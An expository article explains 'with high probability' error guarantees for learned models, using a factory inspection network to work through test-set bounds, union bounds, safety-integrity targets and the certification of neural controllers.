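# "With high probability" guarantees for learned models, and when their probabilities matter in practice

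## What "with high probability" means for a learned model

A statistical guarantee for a learned model puts a limit on how often the model will be wrong, and another on the chance that the first limit doesn't hold. The usual form is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled data, the model errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. These guarantees come from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of drawing general rules from examples. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) traces the field to Russia in the 1960s. The simplest guarantees don't depend on how the model works inside, so they apply to both a neural network and a three-line rule.

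### The inspection network

A hypothetical factory makes 10,000 metal parts a day and photographs each one. A neural network uses the photograph to classify the part as sound or defective. Some classifications will be wrong, and the engineer in charge wants to know how many.

The engineer wants to know the network's *true error*. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) defines this as the probability that a classifier errs on an example from a given distribution. Here, the distribution describes which parts turn up and how often, including those with a hairline crack, those with a blocked hole, and the great majority with nothing wrong. Nobody knows this distribution in full, so nobody can observe the true error. But the engineer can count the network's mistakes on a *sample*, a finite number of parts whose real condition a human inspector has established.

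To infer the true error from the count, the engineer needs the sample to be *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), which means that each part is drawn separately from the same distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf regard this as a safe assumption for handwritten digits from many different writers. They contrast it with drug discovery, where laboratory tests are so expensive that chemists label only a few carefully chosen compounds, and the labelled set is therefore not a random sample. In a factory, a more likely problem is a worn tool that leaves the same burr on four hundred parts in a row. Three thousand parts from that shift contain much less information than three thousand whose serial numbers she picked at random from all of March. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and every result in his tutorial depends on it. Picking parts at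 random from March's output ensures independence for March, but it doesn't show whether April's parts will be like March's.

Two numbers complete the statement. The *error level* ε is the largest true error that the guarantee allows. The *misleading-sample probability* δ is the probability that the sampled data are so unrepresentative that the guarantee is false, and 1 − δ is the *confidence*. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that a learner needs ε because ruling out every error might require seeing every possible input, including rare ones, and needs δ because even a modest claim can fail if the "luck of the draw" produces a very unusual sample. In the factory, ε = 0.001 allows ten wrong verdicts a day on average, and δ = 0.05 allows at most a one-in-twenty chance that the sample misleads the engineer.

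### A guarantee from tests without an error

Suppose the engineer tests the finished network on n fresh parts and it makes no mistakes. We can find how large n must be by first assuming that the network is bad.

1. Let the true error be above ε. Then the network judges any single test part correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The parts are independent, so the probabilities multiply. The network judges all n correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^n.
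3. For any ε between 0 and 1, 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), so (1 − ε)^n is at most e^(−εn).
4. Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ and solving gives n = ln(1/δ)/ε.

Langford obtains the same formula as a special case of his *test-set bound*, a limit on true error computed from data that played no part in building the network. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 2,996 after rounding up. The exact expression 0.999^n first falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995, so 2,995 tests without an error suffice. (A tenfold reduction in ε would take ten times as many tests, whereas a tenfold reduction in δ would add only about 2,300.)

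The 5 percent applies to the worst case, a network whose true error is just over the limit. A network with a true error of 0.002 would pass all 2,995 tests about once in 400 attempts, and one with a true error of 0.01 would pass them less than once in ten trillion. So a clean test is much stronger evidence against an error far above the limit than against one slightly above it.

Step 2 works only if the network was fixed before anyone looked at the test parts, which is Langford's one requirement for applying the bound. If the engineer studies the failures, retrains the network on them and tests it on the same parts again, its weights depend on those parts and the multiplication is no longer valid. In the extreme case, a network that had memorised all 2,995 photographs would be certain to pass, whatever its true error.

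### Several networks and one sample

Engineers usually have more than one candidate. If this engineer has trained twenty networks and plans to install whichever passes, she has twenty chances to be misled by a lucky result.

By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With two dice, the bound on the probability of at least one six is 1/6 + 1/6, or 12/36. The true value is 11/36, because the sum counts the double six twice. The bound holds even when the events are not independent, which matters here because twenty networks tested on the same parts will tend to fail on the same ones.

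Suppose all twenty networks are bad. Each has up to a 5 percent chance of passing 2,995 tests, so the bound on the chance that at least one passes is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which guarantees nothing. Limiting each network's chance of passing to δ/20, or 0.0025, fixes this and takes 5,989 tests. That is only about twice as many tests for twenty times as many candidates, because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In Servedio's general form, the learner selects a rule from a finite collection H because it makes no error on the sample, and (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples suffice. Since H can contain every rule that training might have produced, the same argument is the starting point for bounds based on a model's complexity.

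### Where the idea came from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked a broader version of this question. Bernoulli's classical theorem shows that the frequency of one event approaches its probability over a long run of independent trials. Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked how large a single sample must be for the frequencies of a whole class of events, possibly an infinite one, to all be close to their probabilities with probability at least 1 − η, where η corresponds to δ. They had a draft of these results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968.

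Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached the subject from computer science and added a limit on computing time. He called a class of programs learnable if some procedure can, with high probability and in a feasible number of steps, find a good approximation to any program in the class, whatever the distribution of examples. He used one adjustable parameter, h, to set both the probability of success and the accuracy of the approximation. The procedure had to succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/h, and the program it found could miss at most a fraction 1/h of the cases it should recognise. He noted that two independent parameters would be more precise.

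Valiant's illustration is an urn with a very large number of marbles of S different types. The goal is to draw enough marbles that, with probability above 99 percent, the types drawn include those of all but 1 percent of the marbles in the urn. His upper limit on the number of draws needed is 2h(S + ln h), with h = 100, which comes to 2,921 for ten types. The 1 percent is a share of the marbles, while the 99 percent is the probability that a whole set of draws succeeds, though any particular set either succeeds or fails. The formula does not depend on how common each type is.

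The approach has been called "probably approximately correct learning" since at least 1988, when Angluin and Laird listed the phrase among the keywords of *Learning From Noisy Examples*. "Approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

### What is random

A claim that holds "with 95 percent probability" is incomplete unless it specifies what is random. For a learned model, the randomness may come from the training sample, the test sample, the next input, or random numbers that the engineer generates.

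In Valiant's theory the training sample is random, so the network is random too, since a different month's photographs would have led to different weights. Here δ covers the risk of an unlucky training set. Servedio describes a way to reduce this risk by running the learning procedure several times on fresh samples, then using further labelled examples to pick out a good result. If one run fails with probability 0.1, three independent runs all fail with probability 0.001, though the selection step adds a small risk.

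In the 2,995-part test, only the test sample is random. The network is fixed, and the certificate applies to that network, not to the method that produced it. If the engineer retrains with the same code and photographs but a different random starting point, she gets a new network that nobody has tested.

The number ε refers to the error rate across all parts, so a true error of 0.001 does not mean that each part has a one-in-a-thousand risk of being misclassified. Most classifiers give the same answer every time for the same photograph, so the network is either right or wrong on any particular photograph. The whole 0.001 could come from one rare kind of part that makes up a thousandth of production and that the network always gets wrong.

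The standard example for random numbers that the engineer draws herself is the *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a stored set. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (Mitzenmacher, 2018) uses it to draw this contrast. The filter has a row of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions, each of which maps any item to a random-looking position in the row. To store an item, the program sets the item's k positions to 1. To check an item, it returns "present" if all k of the item's positions are 1. A stored item therefore always gets the right answer. An item outside the set gets a wrong "present", called a false positive, if stored items happen to have set all its positions to 1. If a fraction ρ of the bits are 1, this happens with probability ρ^k. With ten bits for each stored item and seven hash functions, about half the bits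 are 1 and the false positive rate is about 0.8 percent.

That rate is the same for every set of distinct queries chosen independently of the hash functions. Even an adversary who knows the entire stored set cannot predict which item outside it will trigger an error. The engineer can therefore measure the rate on any such set of test queries, and the result will apply to any other.

A *learned* Bloom filter puts a neural network in front of a smaller ordinary Bloom filter. The network scores each item, and the program answers "present" if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it checks the ordinary filter, which holds the stored items that the network scored too low. The combination can take less memory if the stored set has a pattern the network can learn, but it no longer has one error rate for all queries.

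In Mitzenmacher's example, the possible queries are whole numbers below one million. The stored set consists of half the numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, chosen at random, and 500 more from elsewhere. A sensible network learns to answer "present" for everything between 1,000 and 2,000. If queries are spread evenly over the million, they rarely fall in that range, and Mitzenmacher puts the false positive rate at 0.0004. If they are spread evenly over the first hundred thousand, he puts it at 0.0022. His set-up leaves about 500 unstored numbers in the range, which would put the two rates nearer 0.001 and 0.0055. Either way, the rate rises five and a half times while the filter stays the same. If all the queries fall between 1,000 and 2,000, every unstored number produces an error. This can happen without an adversary, since, as Mitzenmacher points out, the web addresses people look up in security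 work might well resemble the ones in the stored set.

He can prove only a weaker kind of statement for the learned filter. If the test queries and the later queries are both sampled from the same distribution, the filter's error rates on the two sets will be close with high probability. By a union bound, the same holds for each of a finite list of thresholds that the engineer tries. If the later queries come from a different distribution, the theorem guarantees little.

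An engineer who finds a 0.8 percent error rate too high can build a second ordinary filter with fresh hash functions and accept an item only if both filters do. For any query fixed in advance, the two filters' errors are independent, so the joint error rate falls to about seven in 100,000. But a second network trained on the same stored set would very probably learn the same crowded range and make the same mistakes in it.

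The ordinary filter is vulnerable too, because its hash functions protect it only while queries do not depend on them. *How to Train Your Filter* (2026) describes how an attacker can find false positives by timing the answers, since positive and negative queries take different amounts of time. To imitate this, its experiments record the false positives in the first half of a stream of queries and replay them at regular intervals in the second half, so that they make up between 2 and 10 percent of the whole stream. The 0.8 percent figure does not apply to a replayed query, because an ordinary filter that got it wrong once will get it wrong every time.

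Like the learned filter, the inspection network repeats its errors. If it mistakes an oil stain for a crack, a second pass over the same photograph gives "defective" again, and on a day when a pump leaks, a third of the parts may be stained. Testing more parts would give the engineer a more precise estimate of the network's error rate on the production she sampled, but it wouldn't make the network more accurate on stained parts.

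### Before the data and after

Suppose the network has made no errors on a test of 2,995 parts. The derivation assumed a network with true error above 0.001 and calculated the chance that it would pass such a test. It did not calculate the chance that a network that passed has a true error of at most 0.001, so it does not support reporting a 95 percent probability of that for this network.

People with a lot of statistical training make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and teachers of research methods. Participants often misread confidence intervals as ranges that contain the true value with the stated probability.

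Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, trace the error to confusing a procedure with its result. A 95 percent procedure gives true statements in 95 percent of repeated samples. Once the data are in, the particular statement is true or false, and the theory attaches no other probability to it. They illustrate this with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating the mean of a continuous population from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger, the procedure reports an interval containing all the real numbers; if not, it reports an empty interval. Before the measurements, it has a 50 percent chance of being right. Afterwards anyone can see whether it was right, and it would be absurd to keep quoting 50 percent. Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, considered whether the stated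 probability applies to a particular interval after the sample is drawn, and Morey and colleagues quote his reply that "the answer is obviously in the negative".

So after a clean test, either the network meets the limit, or it does not and an event with a probability below 5 percent has occurred. The statistician Arthur Bowley made much the same point in the discussion of one of Neyman's papers. He added that weighing the two possibilities requires a judgement of how likely the various values were beforehand, called a *prior probability*.

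Suppose a supplier offers 1,000 networks, of which 990 are bad, with a true error of 0.0015, and ten are good, with a true error of 0.0001. Each is tested on its own sample of 2,995 parts. About eleven of the bad networks and seven of the good ones pass with no errors. The procedure has worked as intended, rejecting nearly 99 percent of the bad networks, but about 60 percent of the networks that pass are bad. If 990 were good and ten bad, more than 700 good networks would pass and most likely no bad ones would. The certificate would have the same wording in both cases, with the same ε and δ.

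The tempting reading is almost exactly right under a uniform prior, which treats every true error between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 2,995 clean tests, the probability of a true error above 0.001 would then be 0.999^2,996, just under 5 percent. But a uniform prior is an odd choice for an inspection network, since it makes a network that is wrong on most parts as likely as one that is right on most. The supplier's record on earlier deliveries would be a better basis for the prior.

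## Setting the two numbers from a reliability requirement

Customers and regulators usually ask for a limit on failures, such as no more than one complaint a month or less than one accident in a given number of hours, rather than for values of ε and δ. The engineer has to work back from that limit to both numbers. The choice of ε depends on how often people use the system and how much harm each error does, and the choice of δ depends on what would happen if the certificate were false.

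### Errors per day and errors per defect

The ten errors a day that ε = 0.001 allows may be too many. If the customer will tolerate only one error a month, and the factory makes about 300,000 parts a month, ε has to be about 0.0000033. These averages hold even if the errors come in clumps, but the chance of a day without errors depends on whether they do. If the parts are independent, a true error of 0.001 makes that chance 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000, and an engineer who wants 95 percent of days to be free of errors needs a true error of about 0.000005.

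An error can also be either of two mistakes: passing a defective part or rejecting a sound one. Suppose one part in a hundred is defective, or 100 a day. If all ten daily errors are defective parts that the network passes, it misses 10 percent of the defects even though it classifies 99.9 percent of all parts correctly. A requirement about missed defects therefore needs an ε that applies only to defective parts, and a test sample of defective parts. With δ = 0.05, showing that the network misses at most 1 percent of defective parts takes a sample of 299 with no misses. To find 299 defective parts at random, a human would have to inspect about 30,000 parts.

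Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* contrasts conventional aircraft software, which engineers test against a precise specification, with a network that recognises birds, for which the only specification may be a large collection of pictures. In the factory, the human inspector's verdict serves as the specification, so ε measures disagreement with the inspector. If two inspectors disagree about one part in 200, a target of one error in 1,000 has no clear meaning until they agree on how to judge those parts.

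### Failures per use, per hour and per fleet

Requirements come in several units. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, match the unit to the job:

- a rate of failures over time, for a system that continuously controls something dangerous;
- a probability of failure on demand, for a system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor;
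- a probability of finishing a mission without failure, where the task has a natural length;
- availability, where the loss grows with the time out of service, as with a telephone exchange.

The choice can hide differences in danger. In air traffic control, they note, a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones, even if the total time lost is the same.

Tests like the engineer's measure errors per use, and multiplying by the number of uses per hour gives errors per hour. If the factory runs around the clock, it makes about 417 parts an hour, so ε = 0.001 allows an average of one error every 2.4 hours. A network that judges a vehicle's camera images might process ten a second, or 36,000 an hour. If every misjudged image counted as a failure, a target of 10^−9 failures per hour would allow errors on fewer than three images in 100 trillion.

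*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), converts probabilities per flight into probabilities per hour by dividing by the length of an average flight. Its list of accepted values puts the probability of a lavatory fire at 2.5 × 10^−7 per flight and 1.5 × 10^−7 per flight hour, which implies an average flight of about an hour and forty minutes. For failures that matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA tells manufacturers to divide by one hour, however long the flight is. Otherwise, a landing system that failed five times in a billion landings would look ten times safer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight.

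For a fleet, the multiplier is the total number of hours flown. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of 10^−9 failures per hour gives a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, assuming each aircraft flies a little over nine hours a day. They consider this requirement reasonable because the system is likely to be one of many on the aircraft that could cause an accident.

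### Official targets

The FAA sets the allowable probability of a failure according to how bad its effects would be.

| Severity | Effect | Allowable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | about 10^−3 or less |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10^−5 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10^−7 or less |
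| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10^−9 or less |

The last figure goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, the British regulator put the probability of a severe accident at about 10^−6 per flight hour and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 percent of such accidents, which left 10^−7 for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a collective total proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and allowed each a probability of 10^−9. By the union bound, the probability that any of them occurs is then at most 10^−7.

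The FAA does not treat 10^−9 as a goal for accident rates, and a calculated probability that meets it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability.

In industrial plants the usual reference is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with two target ranges. The low-demand range is for a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, such as a shutdown valve, and the high-demand range is for one that acts more often or continuously. PR electronics, an instrument maker, sets them out on a poster:

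| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year. A function that has to act once a year and fails one time in 1,000 leaves the plant unprotected about 1.1 × 10^−7 times per hour, near the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in both columns. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 10^−9 as the lowest failure rate that anyone can claim for a continuous or high-demand system, whereas the FAA uses 10^−9 as the highest rate it will normally allow for a catastrophic failure.

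If a defect in the factory's parts could kill someone, the inspection network would belong in the high-demand column, because about four defective parts reach it every hour. Even the loosest limit in that column, 10^−5 dangerous failures per hour, would allow it to miss only about one defective part in 420,000.

Whether such targets should apply to a neural network is debatable. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of workshop slides, deals with random hardware failures and gives credit for *proof tests*, the periodic checks that find a stuck valve so that someone can repair it. A network's errors don't come from wear, so repeating last year's test on an unchanged network would reveal nothing new. Littlewood and Strigini note that the aircraft target of 10^−9 excluded software faults. But they argue that if engineers quantify the rest of a system's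 risk, exempting the software is unreasonable, and someone then has to demonstrate that the software meets its number. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA lets manufacturers rely on *development assurance*, a disciplined process of specifying, building and checking the system that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse. This process provides evidence about how engineers made the system but doesn't produce an ε.

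The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the next edition in early 2027, and IEC lists a clarification about artificial intelligence among the changes to the standard's scope.

Where no official target exists, one can be based on the failure rate of the system that the network would replace. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Similarly, if the factory's human inspectors miss 2 percent of defects, a network that misses 1 percent is an improvement, even though it falls far short of any SIL.

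### What accuracy and confidence cost

Having chosen ε and δ, the engineer can calculate how many tests without an error she needs, which is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε.

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 10^−6 | δ = 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 1,375 | 2,062 |
| ε = 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 | 20,713 |
| ε = 10^−6 | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 13.8 million | 20.7 million |
| ε = 10^−9 | 3.0 billion | 6.9 billion | 13.8 billion | 20.7 billion |

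Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra tests than increasing accuracy. At ε = 0.001, moving δ from 0.05 to 10^−9 makes the misleading-sample probability 50 million times smaller and takes about seven times as many tests. Dividing ε by 1,000 takes 1,000 times as many. Lowering δ takes few extra tests because each one multiplies a bad network's chance of passing by the same factor, so that chance shrinks exponentially. But a type of error that occurs once in a million parts usually won't show up until the engineer has looked at about a million parts. With ε = 10^−6 and δ = 0.05, she would need 300 days' production with a human verdict on every part, and the bottom row is out of reach for most products.

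Lowering δ makes the test longer, and a longer test that allows no errors is harder for a good network to pass. A network with a true error of 0.0001, ten times better than the limit, has a 74 percent chance of getting through 2,995 parts without an error, but only a 13 percent chance of getting through 20,713. A test that tolerates a few errors would reject fewer good networks, but it needs more parts for the same ε and δ.

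The other is that δ covers only bad luck in the draw. The chance that somebody copied the wrong column of serial numbers, or that test photographs leaked into the training set, is surely far above one in a billion. Lowering δ to 10^−9 doesn't reduce these risks, so the certificate as a whole can't be trusted to that level. Past a certain point, the engineer would do better to spend money checking the sampling and the labels.

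### The chance of an error on the next part

Suppose the engineer wants a single number, before she draws the sample, that bounds the chance that the next part will be misclassified. The sample is misleading with probability at most δ, and in that case the guarantee puts no limit on the network's error. If the sample is not misleading, the chance of an error is at most ε. The overall chance of misclassification is therefore at most ε + δ.

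With δ = 0.05 and ε = 10^−9, the sum of the two is 0.050000001. The sum can't fall below δ, so an engineer who makes ε tiny but leaves δ at the customary 0.05 gains almost nothing by this measure. To reduce the sum to 0.001, she could choose ε = 0.0009 and δ = 0.0001, which takes about 10,200 tests.

A δ of 5 percent limits the chance that a network's certificate is false, not the share of parts that go wrong. All the parts that a network judges depend on the same certificate, so a misleading test sample affects every one of them. Consider a company with 200 factories. If each has its own network and its own test sample, the company should expect at most ten false certificates on average. If it tests one network once and copies it to all 200, there is up to a one-in-twenty chance that the certificate is false at every factory, and otherwise it is true at all of them.

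The sum ε + δ is a worst case for any guarantee of this form. It is far too pessimistic for a test that allows no errors, because a network that is wrong about most parts will hardly ever pass. Suppose a regulator tests every network that manufacturers submit, each on its own fresh sample of n parts, and approves only those that make no errors. The chance that a network with true error p passes and then errs on the next part is p(1 − p)^n. This is small for a very good network because it seldom errs, and for a very bad one because it seldom passes. It is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(e(n + 1)). For n = 2,995 that is about 0.00012, or one in 8,100.

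The regulator can promise this without knowing anything about the mix of good and bad networks. Keeping the chance below one in a million takes about 368,000 tests per network, compared with about 18 million to get ε + δ down to one in a million.

The regulator's promise covers all the networks submitted, though, including those that the regulator turns away. Take the supplier described earlier, with 990 bad networks (true error 0.0015) and ten good ones (0.0001). About 18 pass. A submitted network has about a 0.000017 chance of passing and then misjudging the first part, which is well within the promise. An approved network has about a 0.0009 chance of misjudging the first part, more than fifty times higher. If the supplier sent only bad networks, every approved network would have a true error of 0.0015, and the promise would still hold. A factory buys only from the approved networks, so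 it still needs the supplier's record.

### When an average error rate is enough

So far we have assumed that the goal is to control the average error rate. This makes sense if errors are small, repairable and numerous. For example, a factory loses two pounds each time it scraps a sound bracket, so it hardly matters whether it scraps eight or twelve in a day.

Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) makes this condition precise for AI systems in general. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little to people, and they care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He proposed it as a simpler part of *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Developers then don't have to foresee every tricky input, because although the system may do badly for a while when the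 inputs change, retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

In his formal version, the system makes T decisions, and any one of them can lose at most ρ if the system behaves well from then on. The delay k is the number of further decisions the system makes before developers can train on the results of a given one. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to at most a constant times ρk√T. In the factory, with ρ at two pounds and weekly retraining, k is 70,000 and ρk is £140,000. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the total loss, so the allowed loss per decision falls to a tenth. A later restatement, *low vs high stakes alignment*, suggests a delay of one to three months, which would raise ρk in the factory to between about £600,000 and £1.8 million. The bound is useful only if ρk is small compared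 with the total value at stake, so the same errors can be low-stakes with weekly retraining but not with quarterly retraining.

The √T bound is a theorem only for *convex* losses, where a training procedure cannot get stuck at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours. Christiano acknowledges that neural networks don't have convex losses, but he expects them to behave similarly on heuristic grounds. He measures the loss against the best model that training could find. One reader replied that the real alternative may be the human or other system already doing the job, which could be better than any such model. That seems right for the factory, where a network could match the best achievable network and still miss more cracks than the people it replaced.

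Another reader, reviewing the post later, thought that existing techniques were good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved, and that AI remains frightening mostly because it could act abruptly and irreversibly. Christiano was less confident, writing that even if there were so many safeguards that every large change took thousands of small steps, things could go badly wrong if people could not understand the steps. The factory has a mild version of this problem, because an error there can be repaired only if someone notices it. If a certain kind of porous casting looks sound to the human inspectors too, they will label it sound, and retraining on their labels will never correct the error, however cheap each casting is.

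Suppose that the part is a brake component, and that one missed crack could kill a driver. Retraining the network afterwards can't undo a death, so the engineer can't rely on the average and has to limit the chance that a fatal miss ever happens. By the union bound, that chance is at most Nε + δ over N uses. The factory makes 36.5 million parts in ten years. To hold the chance of even one fatal miss in that time to 1 percent, split equally between the two terms, the engineer needs δ = 0.005 and ε of about 1.4 × 10^−10. This requires about 39 billion tests without an error, more than 1,000 times the ten-year output. Even the regulator's promise, that the network will not both pass the test and go on to make a fatal error, would require testing about 37 times the ten-year output. Testing the network alone can't meet such a requirement, so the engineer would need a second, different check on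 each part, or a brake that still works when the component cracks.

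## Testing a finished network on fresh data

The most direct way to guarantee a limit such as one error in 1,000 is to test the finished network on parts it has never seen. The zero-error formula applies only when the network makes no mistakes on the test. Most networks make a few, so the engineer needs a way to turn any number of errors into an upper limit on the true error rate.

The procedure is short:

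1. Freeze the network, including its weights, the score above which it calls a part defective, and any cropping or sharpening of the photographs.
2. Write down what counts as an error, the value of δ and the number of parts to test.
3. Pick the parts at random from the production that the network will judge, for example by drawing serial numbers.
4. Have an inspector judge each part without seeing the network's verdict.
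5. Run the network on the photographs, count its errors and calculate the limit.

The order matters, because the limit is valid only if neither the network nor the size of the test depends on the results.

### From a count of errors to a limit

Suppose the engineer tests 10,000 parts and finds three errors. The *exact binomial bound*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, starts from the probability that a network with true error p makes at most k errors in n independent tests:

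P(at most k errors) = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. For k = 3 and n = 10,000, this probability is about one in four if p is 0.0005 and about one in a hundred if p is 0.001. It falls to 0.05 at p ≈ 0.00078, which is the 95 percent upper limit. The limit comes out below the true error only when the network makes so few errors that a result this good had a probability below δ, so it is wrong with probability at most δ. With no errors the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, the expression behind the figure of 2,995.

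By the same formula, a test that allows errors needs more parts. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, a test that allows one error needs about 4,740 parts, and one that allows three needs about 7,750. But a network with a true error of 0.0001 passes the three-error test 99 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the zero-error test.

*Hoeffding's inequality*, from 1963, applies to the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1, so it also covers partial credit, such as the share of a crack's length that a network outlines correctly. The probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 parts and δ = 0.05, t is 0.0122, so three errors give an upper limit of 0.0125, sixteen times the exact limit.

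Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because its margin must cover the most variable scores possible, half zeros and half ones. Scores with three ones in 10,000 have less than 1/800 of that variance. Certifying ε = 0.001 with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 million tests without an error. The difference is modest for an error rate near one half, where 10,000 tests give a margin of about 0.012 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.008 with the exact bound. The exact bound is the better choice whenever each test has only two outcomes, and Hoeffding's inequality is useful for graded scores. Both require independent tests and a network that does not depend on them.

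### Certifying a neural controller

Control engineers have used tests like this to certify networks that run machinery. In *model predictive control*, a computer simulates what a machine will do next, searches for the best sequence of inputs, applies the first one and starts again. This keeps quantities such as temperature within hard limits, but the search can be too slow to control the machine in real time. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate a slow controller and then certified the network (*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, 2018).

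Hertneck and colleagues use the example of a simulated chemical reactor that a controller must hold at an unstable operating point by adjusting the flow of coolant. They designed the slow controller with tightened limits and proved that it keeps the reactor stable and within its real limits even if every input is off by up to 0.0051, on a scale where the flow runs from 0 to 2. The proof therefore also covers a network that always stays within 0.0051 of the controller's choice. They then only had to check the size of the network's errors, which is easier than proving stability for the network directly. The tolerance had to be large enough for a network to meet, and they considered the error of at most 10^−41 allowed by an earlier design impossible to learn.

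They trained the network on 1.6 million decisions by the slow controller, then simulated the reactor under the network's control from 34,980 randomly drawn starting states. A run passed only if the network stayed within the tolerance at every step until the reactor reached a region where a simple conventional controller could take over. Of these runs, 99.87 percent passed. With δ = 0.01, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), gives a margin of 0.0087. So they could claim, with 99 percent confidence, that the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99 percent of starting states (ε = 0.01). The slow controller took 0.71 seconds per decision and the network took 3 milliseconds, which is over 200 times faster.

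About 45 of the runs failed, so the exact bound would have given an upper limit of 0.18 percent on the failure rate instead of 1 percent. Alternatively, about 1,000 runs with at most three failures would have been enough for the 99 percent claim, and at the observed failure rate the network would have had about a 95 percent chance of passing that test. A shorter test would have been useful, since the whole procedure, including generating the training data, took roughly 500 hours on a four-core computer.

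An ε of 0.01 still allows one bad starting state in a hundred. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) raises this objection to a related family of guarantees with the same two layers of probability, because they cannot rule out rare but critical violations.

In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a real robot arm. They divided the tolerated error between the network's mistakes and the mismatch between their model and the arm. The largest mismatch they measured was 0.06, and they designed for 0.1. The network was again about 200 times faster, at about 1 millisecond per decision, but the problem was harder to learn. The network had 11 inputs instead of two, and even after training on about 50 million examples it met the error criterion at only about 90 percent of sampled points. A run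 passes only if every point along it does, so if the failures were independent, a ten-step run would pass about 35 percent of the time. Nubert and colleagues acknowledged that this was too low for a high-probability guarantee on whole runs, and left the certificate to future work. They saw no failures in the reported experiments, although the network sometimes exceeded the input limits, mainly because of measurement noise combined with an aggressive feedback setting.

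### Later controllers

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) applied the Hoeffding test to a power tool that needs a new decision every millisecond. The slow controller took 116 milliseconds on average, and the network trained to imitate it took 0.24, a 490-fold speedup. In 97.99 percent of 35,000 simulated runs, the network stayed within 2 percent of the slow controller throughout. The test therefore gave 99 percent confidence that the true pass rate was at least 97.1 percent, just above the required 97 percent. But the slow controller has no tightened limits to absorb the network's errors, so this guarantee covers how closely the network imitates it and doesn't establish that the network is safe.

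On the real wrench, the angle at each impact settled at about 0.16 radians when it should have been 0.2. Benazet and colleagues think a mismatch between the simulation and the tool probably caused this. More simulated runs would not have revealed the offset. To address this problem, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) looks for valid intervals that combine a few real trials with many simulated ones.

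Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, replaced Hoeffding's inequality with the *empirical Bernstein inequality*, which uses the variance actually observed in the sample, σ². Its margin is

√(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

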